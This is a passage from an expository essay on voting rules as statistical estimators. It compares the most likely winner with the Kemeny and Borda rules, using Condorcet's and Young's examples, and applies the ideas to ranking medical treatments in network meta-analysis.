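The models can also select two different outright winners. Elkind and Shah give an example with eight ballots in which a and c tie on Borda score, but c is more likely to be best under the ranking model and a is more likely to be best under the tournament model, whatever $p$ is. The differences are again small at moderate accuracy. At $p = 0.6$, c is 4% more likely than a to be best under the ranking model, and a is 10% more likely than c under the tournament model.

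The ranking model seems to describe most uses better. The tournament model's prior is odd when there are many alternatives, because a random tournament on $m$ alternatives has a best one with probability $m/2^{m-1}$, which is one half for four alternatives and about 2% for ten. The biochemists choosing among RNA designs want the most stable one, and stability is a single quantity, so barring ties one design must be best. The tournament model is more natural if an application has several criteria, but someone then has to decide what to choose when no alternative is better than every other.

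### Which voting rules estimate anything?

The argument so far has derived a rule from a noise model. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, first presented in 2005, started instead with common voting rules and asked whether each one is the maximum likelihood estimate under some noise model. They required the votes to be independent given the truth, with the same distribution for every voter. Without independence, every rule would qualify, because a noise model could give probability zero to every set of ballots on which the rule gets the wrong answer.

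They asked it twice, once with a winner as the truth and once with a full ranking. Scoring rules, which give points for each position on a ballot and include Borda's rule and plurality voting, qualify in both senses. For winners, let the probability of a ballot be proportional to $2^{s}$, where $s$ is the number of points that the ballot gives to the true winner. Multiplying over the voters gives 2 to the power of the true winner's total score, so the most likely winner is the alternative with the highest score. For rankings, suppose the true order is $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_m$ and let the probability of a ballot be proportional to

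$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} (m+1-i)^{\,s(c_i)},$$

where $s(c_i)$ is the number of points the ballot gives to $c_i$. The product over all voters has the same form, with total scores as exponents. The largest base belongs to first place, so the likelihood is highest when the alternative with the highest score is there, the next highest is second, and so on.

Splitting an electorate in two gives a test that can rule out other methods. If the votes are independent given the truth, the likelihood of all the ballots is the product of the likelihoods of the two parts. An outcome that maximises both factors also maximises their product. So if a rule gives the same outcome for two electorates but a different one when they merge, it is not a maximum likelihood estimator under any noise model with this kind of independence.

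Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first choices and passes its ballots on to the next choice. If three voters rank the alternatives cab, four abc and six bac, c is eliminated first, its three ballots pass to a, and a beats b by 7 to 6. A second group, with b and c exchanged, also elects a. But among all twenty-six voters, b and c have nine first choices each and a has eight, so a is eliminated first. Single transferable vote therefore cannot be an estimator of the winner.

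It can still be an estimator of the ranking. The two groups elect the same winner but produce different rankings, abc and acb, so the example doesn't rule this out. When two groups produce the same ranking, the last-place alternative has the fewest first choices in each group and therefore in both combined, and the same holds at every later elimination. Conitzer and Sandholm construct a suitable noise model, in which a voter is extremely unlikely to put the truly worst alternative first, somewhat less unlikely to put the second-worst above everything except the worst, and so on up the ranking.

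Bucklin's rule fails in both senses. It counts how many voters rank each alternative first, then how many have it in their top two, and so on, until some alternative has a majority. With the ballots abcde, abcde and bacde, it selects a in the first round. With bdace, bdace, ceabd and cabde, it also selects a, because all four voters have a in their top three. The two groups also have the same full Bucklin ranking. When the groups merge, five of the seven voters have b in their top two and only four have a, so b wins.

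Conitzer and Sandholm found no commonly used rule that qualifies for winners but fails for rankings, so they built a hybrid to show that one can exist. It chooses the winner by a rule that qualifies for winners, such as Borda's, and orders the rest by a rule that fails for rankings, such as Copeland's, which counts pairwise victories minus pairwise defeats. The example is contrived, but it proves that neither property implies the other.

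Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, later gave a general answer. The logarithm of a product of likelihoods is a sum, so every estimator of this kind gives each possible outcome some points per ballot and selects the outcome with the most points. Conversely, we can exponentiate any such table of points and treat the results as probabilities, provided they add up to the same total for every outcome. The Kemeny rule fits this description if the outcomes are rankings and each ballot gives a ranking one point for every pair they order the same way.

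### When the truth is only a winner

Under the ranking model, two groups of voters can each make the same candidate most likely to be best, yet make a different candidate most likely when they are combined. Condorcet's example with sixty voters shows this. At $p = 0.55$, their ballots make b most likely to be best, and so do the same ballots from a second group of sixty. Combining the groups doubles every margin, which has the same effect as replacing $r$ by $r^2$, and c then has a 61% chance of being best among all 120 voters.

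The votes are independent given a whole ranking, but they are not independent given only that b is best. The order of a and c is still unknown, and all the voters respond to that same order, so one voter's judgement of a and c helps to predict the next voter's. The Conitzer and Sandholm test for winners assumes that the winner alone determines the distribution of every vote.

It is easy to work out what such a noise model looks like if voters judge the pairs independently and the model treats all alternatives alike. If the truth is only "a is best", nothing distinguishes b from c, so a judgement between them must be a coin flip. Judgements between a and a rival are right with some probability $p$. The likelihood that a is best is then a constant times

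$$p^{\,B(a)}\,(1-p)^{\,n(m-1)-B(a)},$$

and for every $p$ above 1/2 it is largest for the alternative with the highest Borda score. Xia and Conitzer (2011), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach Towards Aggregating Partial Orders*, proved a general form of this. When the outcome is a single alternative, Borda's is the only rule that comes from independent pairwise judgements and treats the alternatives alike. Pivato traces the coin-flip model for ordinary ballots to an article that Young published in 1986.

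Under this noise model, Borda's rule finds the most likely winner at any level of accuracy, not only near 1/2. But the model assumes that voters guess when comparing two options that aren't the best, and people who can recognise the best option can usually tell a good one from a bad one as well. In Condorcet's election between Peter, Paul and Jack, 69 of the 81 voters preferred Paul to Jack. If Peter were the best candidate, the model would imply that all 81 were guessing between Paul and Jack, and 81 coin flips come out that lopsided less than once in ten billion tries.

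### Accuracy that varies

Both pairwise models also assume that every comparison is equally hard. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon let voters be more accurate when two alternatives are further apart in the true ranking. If $p(k)$ is the chance of a correct judgement about alternatives $k$ places apart, the most likely ranking is the one that maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \ln\!\left(\frac{p(k)}{1-p(k)}\right) \times \bigl(\text{agreeing votes on pairs } k \text{ places apart}\bigr).$$

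If accuracy is the same at every distance in the ranking, the logarithms are all equal and the rule is again the Kemeny rule. If accuracy rises with distance, the most likely ranking may not put the Condorcet winner first. In their example, nine voters prefer a to each of b, c and d by 5 to 4, b to c by 5 to 4, b to d by 7 to 2, and c to d by 6 to 3. The Kemeny ranking is abcd. But if voters compare neighbours correctly 60% of the time, alternatives two places apart 77% and alternatives three places apart 84%, the most likely ranking is bacd. Each ranking puts its first alternative three places above d, a distance at which voters seldom err, and the 7–2 vote for b over d fits that far better than the 5–4 vote for a over d.

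The two estimates also agree more often when accuracy rises with distance. For Condorcet's sixty voters and constant accuracy, they differ whenever $p$ is below 0.556. Making the log-odds of a correct judgement 0.1 higher for the top and bottom alternatives than for neighbours increases accuracy for that pair by about two percentage points. Under Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon's formula, the estimates then differ only if the accuracy for neighbours is between about 0.574 and 0.597. Below that range, b heads the most likely ranking as well. This change in the ranking is why the estimates agree more often, since b is the most likely winner over a wider range than before. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon found the same pattern numerically in polls of three to twelve voters on three alternatives, but could not prove it.

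Differences in accuracy between voters are simpler to handle. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon cite a 1982 result of Nitzan and Paroush for choices between two alternatives, where the best rule is a majority vote that weights each voter by the logarithm of their odds of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time counts as much as 5.4 voters who are right 60% of the time. The same weights work for rankings. The earlier derivation still holds when each tally is replaced by a weighted one, and the most likely winner may still not be first in the most likely ranking.

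Under some noise models, the two estimates never differ, apart from ties. One example is the ranking model that Conitzer and Sandholm constructed for scoring rules. With three alternatives, Borda points and a true order of abc, the ballot probabilities are 37.5% for abc, 25% for bac, 18.8% for acb, 8.3% for bca, 6.3% for cab and 4.2% for cba. These probabilities are fairly plausible, since a voter orders a and b correctly 63% of the time, b and c 71%, and a and c 81%. Here too, accuracy is highest for the pair that is furthest apart.

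Suppose $a$ has a higher total score than $b$. In a ranking with $b$ first and $a$ in position $i$, swapping the two multiplies the likelihood by $m/(m+1-i)$ raised to the difference between their scores. This factor is greater than 1, so each ranking with $b$ first has a more likely partner with $a$ first, and the total likelihood of the rankings with $a$ first is larger. The alternative with the highest score is therefore both the most likely winner and the top of the most likely ranking.

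This argument fails under the Mallows model because swapping two alternatives also changes how they compare with everything ranked between them. In Condorcet's example, c beats b, but swapping them in the ranking bac gives cab and reduces the number of votes that agree with the ranking from 95 to 85.

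## When do they disagree, and how much does it matter?

Swapping two alternatives proves nothing under the Mallows model, but a similar argument works for a Condorcet winner if c is moved to the top, with the others left in their existing order, instead of being swapped with b. This gives a simple bound on when the two estimates can differ. The derivation is original, though one special case matches a published theorem discussed below.

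### A margin that rules out disagreement

Suppose c beats every rival by at least $w$ votes. In any ranking that starts with b, moving c up to first place adds at least $w$ agreeing votes for each alternative c passes, because the ranking now sides with the majority on that pair. Moving c up by $j$ places therefore multiplies the likelihood by at least $r^{wj}$.

The new ranking starts with c and then b. Since c could have come from any of the $m-1$ places below b, there are $m-1$ rankings starting with b that all turn into the same new one. Together they have at most $r^{-w} + r^{-2w} + \dots + r^{-(m-1)w}$ times its likelihood. Adding up over all orders of the remaining alternatives gives

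$$\frac{W(b)}{W(c)} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} r^{-wj} \;<\; \frac{1}{r^{w}-1}.$$

The last expression is at most 1 when $r^w$ is at least 2, so c is then both the most likely winner and the top of the most likely ranking. This requires c to beat every rival by at least 4 votes at $p = 0.55$, at least 18 votes at $p = 0.51$, and at least 1 vote if voters are right at least two thirds of the time.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, unlike the earlier condition that $r$ exceed $(m-1)!$, which required near-perfect voters for ten alternatives. The earlier condition also covers elections with no Condorcet winner, where the new bound doesn't apply, but the new bound is much tighter when there is one. For Condorcet's sixty voters, where c wins each of its comparisons by two votes, the sum with $m = 3$ is below 1 once $p$ passes 0.560, and c actually takes the lead at 0.556.

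The margin between c and b matters more than c's other margins, because c has to pass b in every case. If c beats b by $d$ votes and each of the others by at least $w$, the same steps give a ratio below $r^{-d}/(1-r^{-w})$. At $p = 0.55$, a ten-vote win over b keeps c ahead of b even if c beats each of the others by only one vote.

So when there is a Condorcet winner, the two estimates can differ only if the votes barely separate it from some rival. With $n$ voters, the expected margin between neighbours in the true ranking is $n(2p-1)$. This reaches the size needed to rule out a difference at about 35 voters for $p = 0.55$ and about 870 for $p = 0.51$. These numbers are only a rough guide because margins vary by chance. With 100 voters at $p = 0.55$, a given pair of neighbours still has a margin below four about a quarter of the time.

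### A majority winner that is probably not the best

The majority criterion requires a voting rule to elect any alternative that more than half the voters rank first. The Condorcet criterion requires it to elect any Condorcet winner. Choosing the most likely winner violates both, as in Condorcet's sixty-voter example at $p = 0.55$. Azari Soufiani and colleagues constructed a family of elections in which the violation is larger.

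One member of the family has 100 voters and ten alternatives. Fifty-one voters rank c first and b second. The other 49 rank b first and c last. The voters split evenly on every pair among the other eight alternatives. So c beats every other alternative by 51 to 49, while b loses only to c and beats the other eight unanimously.

At $p = 0.55$, b has a 66% chance of being best and c has 34%. For c to be best, nine two-vote majorities must all be right, whereas b needs only one of them to be wrong. The ratio of nearly 2 to 1 is the upper bound for ten alternatives and two-vote margins. The accuracy that best fits these ballots under the Mallows model is even lower, about 0.53, which makes b three times as likely as c to be best. c is more likely to be best only when $p$ exceeds 0.586.

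One can fairly object to reading too much into this election, because half the voters put c first and the other half put it last. The Mallows model can explain such a split only as noise. Anyone who received these ballots should question the noise model before rejecting the majority's choice.

The published theorem has its inequality the wrong way round. It puts the failure at $\varphi < 1/\sqrt{2}$, which means $p$ above 0.586, but the example fails below that accuracy. The full version by Azari Soufiani and colleagues corrects the theorem and leaves the old inequality in a footnote. Xia (2016), in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules*, confirms that it was a typo and settles what happens at every other accuracy. Under the Mallows model, the most likely winner is always the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if

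$$\frac{\varphi\,(1-\varphi^{m-1})}{1-\varphi} \;\le\; 1.$$

The left side is the sum $\varphi + \varphi^2 + \dots + \varphi^{m-1}$, which is the margin bound with $w = 1$. With an even number of voters, no margin can be 1, so the smallest possible win is by two votes and $\varphi^2$ takes the place of $\varphi$. This explains why the family of examples stops failing at 0.586 although Xia's limit is higher. The accuracies needed to guarantee that a Condorcet winner is the most likely winner are:

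| Alternatives | Any number of voters | Even number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.576 |
| 5 | 0.658 | 0.581 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.586 |

Violating these criteria is a serious fault in a rule for settling conflicts of preference, since a majority could reasonably feel cheated. It is less clearly a fault in a rule for finding the best alternative, because a rule that always obeyed the Condorcet criterion would sometimes choose an alternative less likely to be best. Choosing the most likely winner does satisfy monotonicity, which means that moving an alternative c up on a ballot never hurts c. This holds because moving c up one place multiplies the likelihood of every ranking that starts with c by $r$, and multiplies the likelihood of any other ranking by at most $r$.

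Xia also proves that no rule has a better worst-case chance of success, across all possible true rankings, than choosing the most likely winner and breaking ties at random. This weakens the objection to the uniform prior. Relabelling the alternatives doesn't change the Mallows model, so this rule succeeds equally often under every true ranking. A rule with a better worst case would therefore also have a better average, and choosing the most likely winner already gives the best average.

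### How much accuracy is at stake?

The earlier proof in favour of Borda scores covers only voters who are almost purely guessing. For ten voters and ten alternatives, the proof requires $1/r$ to be within $2^{-450}$ of 1, but $1/r$ is about 0.82 at $p = 0.55$. The evidence for using Borda scores at realistic accuracies therefore comes from simulation.

With three alternatives and a few voters, we can calculate exactly how much the choice of method matters. Suppose each pair receives five independent judgements at $p = 0.55$. Over all possible tallies, the most likely winner is the best alternative 44.7% of the time, and the top of the Kemeny ranking is the best 44.2% of the time if ties are broken at random. A blind guess would be right 33.3% of the time. Most of the half-point difference comes from ties between Kemeny rankings. The two methods give different winners without a tie in just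 under 2% of cases, when c beats both others by 3 to 2 and b beats a by 5 to 0. In these cases b is the most likely winner, but its chance of being best is only 44%, against 40% for c, which tops the Kemeny ranking.

Procaccia and colleagues simulated larger elections by drawing votes around a known true ranking. They recorded how often each of several voting rules found the best alternative, with 10,000 runs for each point on their graphs. With ten alternatives, ten voters and $p = 0.55$, Borda's rule beat the Kemeny rule, plurality voting and the other standard rules by what they call a large margin. Its success rate was almost indistinguishable from that of the true optimum, which they estimated by sampling rankings in proportion to their probability. They found the same pattern with twenty alternatives, a hundred voters and $p = 0.505$, and when voters judged pairs independently instead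 of submitting rankings.

At $p = 0.6$, again with ten voters and ten alternatives, Borda's rule still did best, but the gap was smaller because most of the rules did well. Procaccia and colleagues chose values of $p$ at which differences would be visible, so their graphs don't show how large the gap is in a typical application. Ties may also explain some of Kemeny's poor results, as in the small example above, because ten voters often split evenly and the researchers broke ties at random.

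These simulations test whether Borda's rule is a good approximation to the most likely winner when the noise model is correct. They can't test the noise model, because the votes come from it.

Elkind and Shah measured how often the most likely winner depends on $p$. They generated 5,000 elections for each setting, with five or seven voters, five or seven alternatives, and ten levels of noise from $p \approx 0.91$ down to pure guessing. For each election they listed every alternative that was the most likely winner at some value of $p$. The lists averaged fewer than 1.3 alternatives, and at every noise level tested, more than 80% of elections had only one.

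An alternative that is the most likely winner at every $p$ must have the highest Borda score, because the most likely winner near $p = 1/2$ does, and must top a Kemeny ranking, because the most likely winner near $p = 1$ does. So, leaving ties aside, Borda's rule and the Kemeny rule chose different winners in fewer than one in five of these elections. A disagreement also need not matter much, since by the Kemeny rule's own measure, the best ranking with the Borda winner at the top was on average only about 1% worse than the Kemeny ranking. In the same simulations, assuming that the truth might be a cyclic tournament also rarely changed the winner.

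Simulations with the Mallows model may hide the difficulty that comes from adding alternatives. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) finds that, at a fixed $\varphi$, the chance that the truly best alternative is the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner stays roughly constant as the number of alternatives grows. This seems to be because voters seldom confuse alternatives that are far apart. With ten alternatives and $p = 0.55$, a Mallows voter orders the best and the worst correctly 78% of the time, so most of the added alternatives are unlikely to displace the best one. If $\varphi$ is instead rescaled to keep the ballots about equally noisy relative to their length, the chance falls as alternatives are added. Which version is realistic depends on whether the extra alternatives are obviously bad. Ten drafts of similar quality are harder to choose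 between than three good drafts and seven poor ones, even if the voters are the same.

### Many voters

If $p$ stays fixed and the number of voters grows, the difference disappears. The truly best alternative's margins over its rivals grow in proportion to the number of voters, while the margin required by the bound stays the same. Eventually it beats every rival by enough to be both the most likely winner and the top of the Kemeny ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved this for the Mallows model and showed that the most likely winner under the tournament model also converges on the best alternative.

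They then asked what happens if the truth is a tournament that may contain cycles. As the number of voters $n$ grows, the ranking model's most likely winner still agrees with the Kemeny rule. This is because the numbers of votes that agree with different rankings typically differ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so the most likely ranking soon becomes more probable than all the others combined. But with five or more alternatives, the tournament model can keep choosing a different winner from the Kemeny rule, however many people vote.

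Azari Soufiani and colleagues simulated 3,000 elections per setting, with five alternatives and between 100 and 2,000 voters. They used Tideman's rule to approximate the tournament model's most likely winner. It disagreed with the Kemeny rule about 30% of the time when $p$ was 0.91 or 0.67, and about 10% of the time when $p$ was 0.53. When they drew votes from the Mallows model instead, with five alternatives and 100 voters, the two rules agreed in all 10,000 elections.

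The 30% figure comes from a tournament in which each alternative is better than two others and worse than the remaining two. No alternative is best, so neither rule could have picked the right one. The result shows that the two rules resolve a cycle differently, but it gives no reason to expect a serious mistake when one alternative is best.

### Computing the exact answer

Finding the most likely winner is NP-hard. The proof for very accurate voters already implied this, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues extended it to every fixed accuracy. Their proof copies each ballot $t$ times, which has the same effect as replacing $r$ by $r^t$. With enough copies, the problem for barely competent voters becomes the problem for nearly perfect ones, where the most likely winner is the top of a Kemeny ranking. They also showed that the problem is at least as hard as any that a polynomial-time algorithm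 could solve by sending one batch of questions to an NP solver.

These results describe how the work grows with the number of alternatives, and for small numbers an exact calculation is easy. For a set $S$ of alternatives, let $F(S)$ be the sum of $r^{\text{agreeing votes}}$ over all orders of $S$, counting only votes between members of $S$. Some alternative $x$ must come first in each order. It contributes its votes over the rest of the set, and the remaining alternatives can follow in any order. Writing $n(x,S)$ for the votes for $x$ over the other members of $S$,

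$$F(S) \;=\; \sum_{x \in S} r^{\,n(x,S)}\, F(S \setminus \{x\}), \qquad F(\emptyset) = 1.$$

We compute and store $F$ for each set, starting with the empty set and working up to larger ones. If $A$ is the set of all alternatives, then $W(a) = r^{B(a)}\,F(A \setminus \{a\})$, so a single table gives every alternative's chance of being best.

With 16 alternatives there are about 21 trillion rankings but only 65,536 subsets, and filling the table requires 524,288 additions. A laptop can do this almost instantly if the program stores logarithms so that the large powers of $r$ don't overflow. Twenty alternatives require about ten million additions. With around thirty, the table has a billion entries and memory becomes the main obstacle.

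Replacing the sum with a maximum turns the same recursion into a method for finding the Kemeny ranking. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) uses a similar table, with one entry for every non-empty subset of the candidates. For up to about twenty alternatives, computing time is therefore no reason to use the top of the Kemeny ranking or Borda scores instead of the most likely winner. The sum requires a value for $p$, which the Kemeny rule and Borda scores do not, but with this few alternatives one can repeat the calculation for several plausible values and see whether the winner changes.

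## Is the response most likely to be best the right one to pick?

With twenty alternatives or fewer, it is easy to compute which one is most likely to be best. But that alternative can still be a poor choice, depending on how bad a mistake would be.

### Fitting one ranking or averaging over many

Procaccia and colleagues use "maximum likelihood" in the title of their article on selecting alternatives, but the term only loosely describes the most likely winner. Many rankings put a first, and their likelihoods can differ, so "a is best" has no single likelihood.

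One way round the problem is to consider all the rankings that put an alternative first and score it by the one that fits the votes best. This is maximum likelihood in the strict sense, and it selects the top of the Kemeny ranking. The other way is to average the likelihood over those rankings with a prior, which selects the alternative most likely to be best. Statisticians call the first score a profile likelihood and the second a marginal likelihood. The profile likelihood uses only the best-fitting ranking for each alternative, so in Condorcet's example the poor fit of the ranking cab doesn't count against c.

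Some statisticians would object to averaging on principle. *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods* explains that frequentists regard a medical treatment's effect as a fixed unknown number, so "the probability that A is better than B" strictly makes no sense to them.

Anyone who uses a prior must still decide what to do with the resulting probabilities. Pivato distinguishes choosing the estimate with the highest probability from choosing the action with the highest expected utility, and notes that the first is a special case of the second. The most probable estimate is the best choice if being exactly right is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0.

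### What each answer minimises

Azari Soufiani and colleagues build this idea into a framework with three parts: a noise model, a set of possible decisions, and a loss function $L(\theta, d)$, which gives the cost of decision $d$ when the truth is $\theta$. The best decision is the one with the smallest expected loss,

$$\sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid \text{votes})\, L(\theta, d).$$

Suppose we must choose a complete ranking, and the loss is 0 if it is exactly right and 1 if it contains any error. The expected loss is then one minus the probability that the chosen ranking is right, so with a uniform prior the best choice is the most likely ranking. If we must choose a single alternative, and the loss is 0 if it is truly first and 1 otherwise, the best choice is the alternative most likely to be first.

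Both losses are all-or-nothing, which is especially odd for rankings. The ranking loss is the same whether an estimate swaps the ninth and tenth alternatives or reverses the whole order. Most people who need a ranking want few pairs in the wrong order. For Condorcet's sixty voters at $p = 0.55$, the expected number of misordered pairs is 0.80 for cba and 0.78 for bca. So even someone who wants the full ranking may do better with b on top, although cba is the most likely ranking. The two estimates disagree partly because one is for a winner and the other for a ranking, but also because the loss behind the most likely ranking is the same for every wrong ranking, however close to correct.

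Xia defines a more forgiving loss for picking one alternative, the Borda loss, which counts how many of the others are truly better than the one chosen. At $p = 0.57$, c has overtaken b as the most likely winner among the sixty voters, but it still does worse on this measure:

| Alternative | Truly first | Truly second | Truly third | Expected number of better alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
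| a | 0.9% | 17.8% | 81.3% | 1.80 |
| b | 46.3% | 52.1% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| c | 52.8% | 30.1% | 17.1% | 0.64 |

If b isn't the best, it is almost certainly second, whereas if c isn't the best, there is a substantial risk that it is the worst. If the best alternative is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, b is the better choice whenever the second-best is worth more than about 0.3. Under the Borda loss, b remains the better choice until $p$ reaches about 0.584, even though c becomes the most likely to be best at 0.556.

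### Highest expected quality

Rankings don't show how much better one response is than the next. If we know something about quality itself, we can pursue a third aim, picking the response with the highest expected quality.

Suppose response A is known to have a quality of 0.5. Nine other responses have independent qualities, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A has the highest expected quality, but it is the best of the ten only if all nine others fall below 0.5. Each does so with probability 69.1%, so A's chance of being best is $0.691^9$, or 3.6%. The other nine split the remaining probability equally, at 10.7% each.

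Picking the response most likely to be best therefore means rejecting A. This raises the probability of picking the best response by seven percentage points but lowers expected quality by half a standard deviation, which seems a bad choice for almost any purpose. A is better than any given rival 69% of the time. On average, 2.8 responses are better than A, while 4.7 are better than each of the others. Each of the other nine is also slightly more likely to be the worst of the ten (11.1%) than the best.

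A has a low chance of being best because it has to beat all nine rivals at once, and at least one of their nine draws will probably be high. But nobody knows in advance which rival will get the high draw, so picking one of the nine gets a typical draw rather than the highest.

Picking the response most likely to be best makes sense when only the best has any value, as in a bet on the winner of a race or a question with one correct answer. The most likely ranking suits a bet on the exact finishing order. For a cover letter, maximising expected quality makes more sense, because a letter slightly worse than the best available is nearly as useful.

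Sometimes a response is useful only if it passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1, A is certain to fail and each of the others has a 16% chance of passing. If the threshold is 0.4, A is certain to pass and each of the others has about a one in three chance. The biochemists choosing an RNA design could be in either position, depending on how stable the molecule has to be.

### Choosing between medical treatments

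Medical researchers have faced this choice for years. A network meta-analysis combines trials of several treatments, even if some of those treatments were never compared directly. For example, a trial of A against B and a trial of A against C give indirect evidence about how B compares with C. A Bayesian analysis then draws thousands of samples from the probability distribution of the treatment effects and ranks the treatments in each sample. The share of samples in which a treatment comes first is its estimated probability of being best. According to *Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* (2024), this was probably the most common ranking measure until recently.

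One objection to picking the option most likely to be best is that the probability of being best can exaggerate unimportant differences. *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* gives an example with thrombolytics, drugs that dissolve blood clots. Treatment G has a 51.7% chance of being the most effective at reducing deaths within 30 to 35 days, followed by E with 21.5% and B with 18.3%. But G's estimated effect is close to those of B and E, and the difference is unlikely to matter clinically. A doctor could reasonably prefer B if it were cheaper or had fewer side effects.

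The probability of being best also favours treatments that researchers have barely studied. A treatment with a very uncertain effect could be excellent or terrible, so it often has a high chance of being best and also of being worst. This problem is close to the opposite of what critics sometimes say, which is that the measure ignores uncertainty. Suppose we know that three treatments are equally good, and a fourth is in fact just as good but has only one small trial behind it. If we start with no view about the fourth treatment's effect, its chance of being best, averaged over the possible results of that trial, is 50%, and so is its chance of being worst.

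*Degree irregularity and rank probability bias in network meta-analysis* (Davies and Galla, 2020) describes an earlier simulation study by Kibret and colleagues, in which the estimated chance of being best was too high for the treatment with the fewest trials and too low for the one with the most. Davies and Galla then simulated trials of four treatments in networks of five shapes, starting with cases where all four were equally effective. They found that uneven numbers of trials bias the probabilities of all the ranks, not just first place, and that adding trials to even out the numbers can reduce the bias. Choosing the wrong treatment does no harm when all are equally effective, but the bias does harm when a little-studied treatment is worse than its rivals and still looks most likely to be best.

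A better prior removes some of this bias. Efthimiou and White (2019), in *The dark side of the force*, show that singling out the best-performing treatment exaggerates its effect, because its high estimate is often partly due to luck. They recommend models that assume the treatments have broadly similar effects and so shrink large estimates. Suppose a new treatment has an estimated benefit of 1.0 with a standard error of 1, and an established one has an estimated benefit of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2. With no prior information, the new treatment has a 62% chance of being better. If treatment effects typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimates shrink to 0.2 and 0.6, and the chance falls to 20%.

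Shrinkage doesn't solve the whole problem, though, because the aim of picking the response most likely to be best can itself favor uncertain responses. In the ten-response example, the most uncertain responses have the best chance of being best even though all the probabilities are correct.

Apsemidis, Mavridis and Demiris (2025), in *Network Meta Analysis of Mean Survival*, express different aims in choosing a cancer treatment as loss functions, measuring benefit in years of life gained. An all-or-nothing loss selects the treatment most likely to be best. Their "regret" loss is the number of years by which the chosen treatment falls short of the best one. Minimising its expected value selects the treatment with the largest expected benefit, because the expected benefit of the best treatment is the same whatever one chooses. Squaring the regret penalises large shortfalls more heavily. They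 also describe a more cautious rule, which first discards treatments that do worse than a reference treatment and then keeps those within a clinically unimportant distance of the best.

Another common summary is SUCRA, the "surface under the cumulative ranking curve". In Davies and Galla's formula, it depends only on a treatment's expected rank, scaled so that a treatment certain to be first scores 1 and one certain to be last scores 0. The expected rank is one plus the expected number of better treatments, so choosing the treatment with the highest SUCRA minimises Xia's Borda loss. In the ten-response example, A scores 0.69 and each of the others scores 0.48. SUCRA favours long shots less than the probability of being best does, but like any measure based on ranks, it ignores how large the differences between treatments are.

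### Adding weak alternatives

Young preferred the most likely ranking for a different reason: he wanted a method that ranks the serious contenders the same way regardless of which weak alternatives are on the ballot. Borda's method doesn't do this, as Young showed with an example of 100 voters and six alternatives. Each entry in the table is the number of voters who prefer the alternative in that row to the one in that column.

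| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 51 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
| b | 49 | – | 68 | 56 | 52 | 58 |
| c | 46 | 32 | – | 70 | 66 | 75 |
| d | 42 | 44 | 30 | – | 41 | 64 |
| e | 40 | 48 | 34 | 59 | – | 34 |
| f | 38 | 42 | 25 | 36 | 66 | – |

If only a, b and c are on the ballot, their Borda scores are 117 for b, 105 for a and 78 for c. Adding d, e and f, which lose to all three, reverses that order, with 289 for c, 285 for a and 283 for b. c gains because it beats the weak alternatives by wider margins than b does, even though 68 of the 100 voters prefer b to c.

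The Kemeny ranking is abc without the weak alternatives and abcdfe with them. If some alternatives occupy neighbouring places in a Kemeny ranking, their order is also a Kemeny ranking of those alternatives alone. Young called this property local stability. Suppose a different order of a, b and c agreed with more votes. We could then rearrange those three within the full ranking without changing how any of them compares with d, e or f. The rearranged ranking would agree with more votes than abcdfe, so abcdfe couldn't have been a Kemeny ranking.

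The guarantee doesn't cover alternatives ranked in between. In Young's example, thirteen voters prefer c to a by 7 to 6, so c wins if b is absent. When b is added, the Kemeny ranking is abc, which puts a ahead of c.

Picking the most likely winner has a good defense against Young's argument. If the noise model is right, votes about a weak alternative are evidence about the strong ones, and ignoring them wastes information. Suppose four voters split 2–2 between a and b and 2–2 between b and d, but unanimously prefer a to d. The direct vote between a and b doesn't show which is better, but at $p = 0.6$, a has a 56% chance of being best and b has 33%, because the unanimous votes for a over d suggest that a is good. Adding an alternative that nobody votes on would leave the relative chances of the others unchanged.

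The same reasoning gives little support to Borda's result for the 100 voters. These are original calculations from Young's table, again with a uniform prior. Without d, e and f, b is most likely to be best if $p$ is below about 0.535, and a is if $p$ is higher. With them, c is most likely to be best if $p$ is below about 0.5014, b if it is between there and about 0.536, and a if it is higher. So the weak alternatives change the answer only when voters are almost guessing or when $p$ is in a narrow range around 0.535. The Kemeny ranking agrees with 901 of the 1,500 pairwise votes, which suggests that $p$ is about 0.6. At that accuracy, a has a 68% chance of being best and b has 32%, with or without d, e and f.

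The weak alternatives matter so little because the votes between them and the strong ones largely cancel out when a, b and c are compared. Every ranking that puts a, b and c above d, e and f agrees with the same 557 votes between the two groups, whatever the order within each group. Those votes can therefore affect the comparison only through rankings that place a weak alternative above a strong one. At $p = 0.6$, such rankings have a combined probability of less than one in ten thousand. When voters are almost guessing, these rankings remain plausible, and the votes against weak alternatives count for much more.

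With ten voters instead of a hundred, the order of the strong and weak alternatives would be much less certain, so the votes against weak alternatives would matter more. Borda scores give those votes full weight in either case. With a hundred voters and $p = 0.6$, c has the highest Borda score but less than one chance in ten million of being best. That figure is too extreme to take literally, because the tallies vary more from pair to pair than a single value of $p$ would produce. But Young's criticism of Borda's method holds for this election, and it largely doesn't apply to picking the most likely winner.

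## What if several candidates can be kept?

If a decision-maker can keep several alternatives and test them, the choice between b and c in Condorcet's example matters much less. In EteRNA, for example, thousands of players propose RNA designs every week, and the players vote on which ones the laboratory should synthesise. The laboratory can make only a small number, k, which it then tests to find out which fold well. k is eight in lecture slides by Shah, who co-wrote the article on selecting sets. One great design among the k is enough, however bad the others are. Product developers do something similar when they use a market survey to choose which prototypes to build and then let a focus group pick the best one.

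### Shortlists, teams and ordered lists

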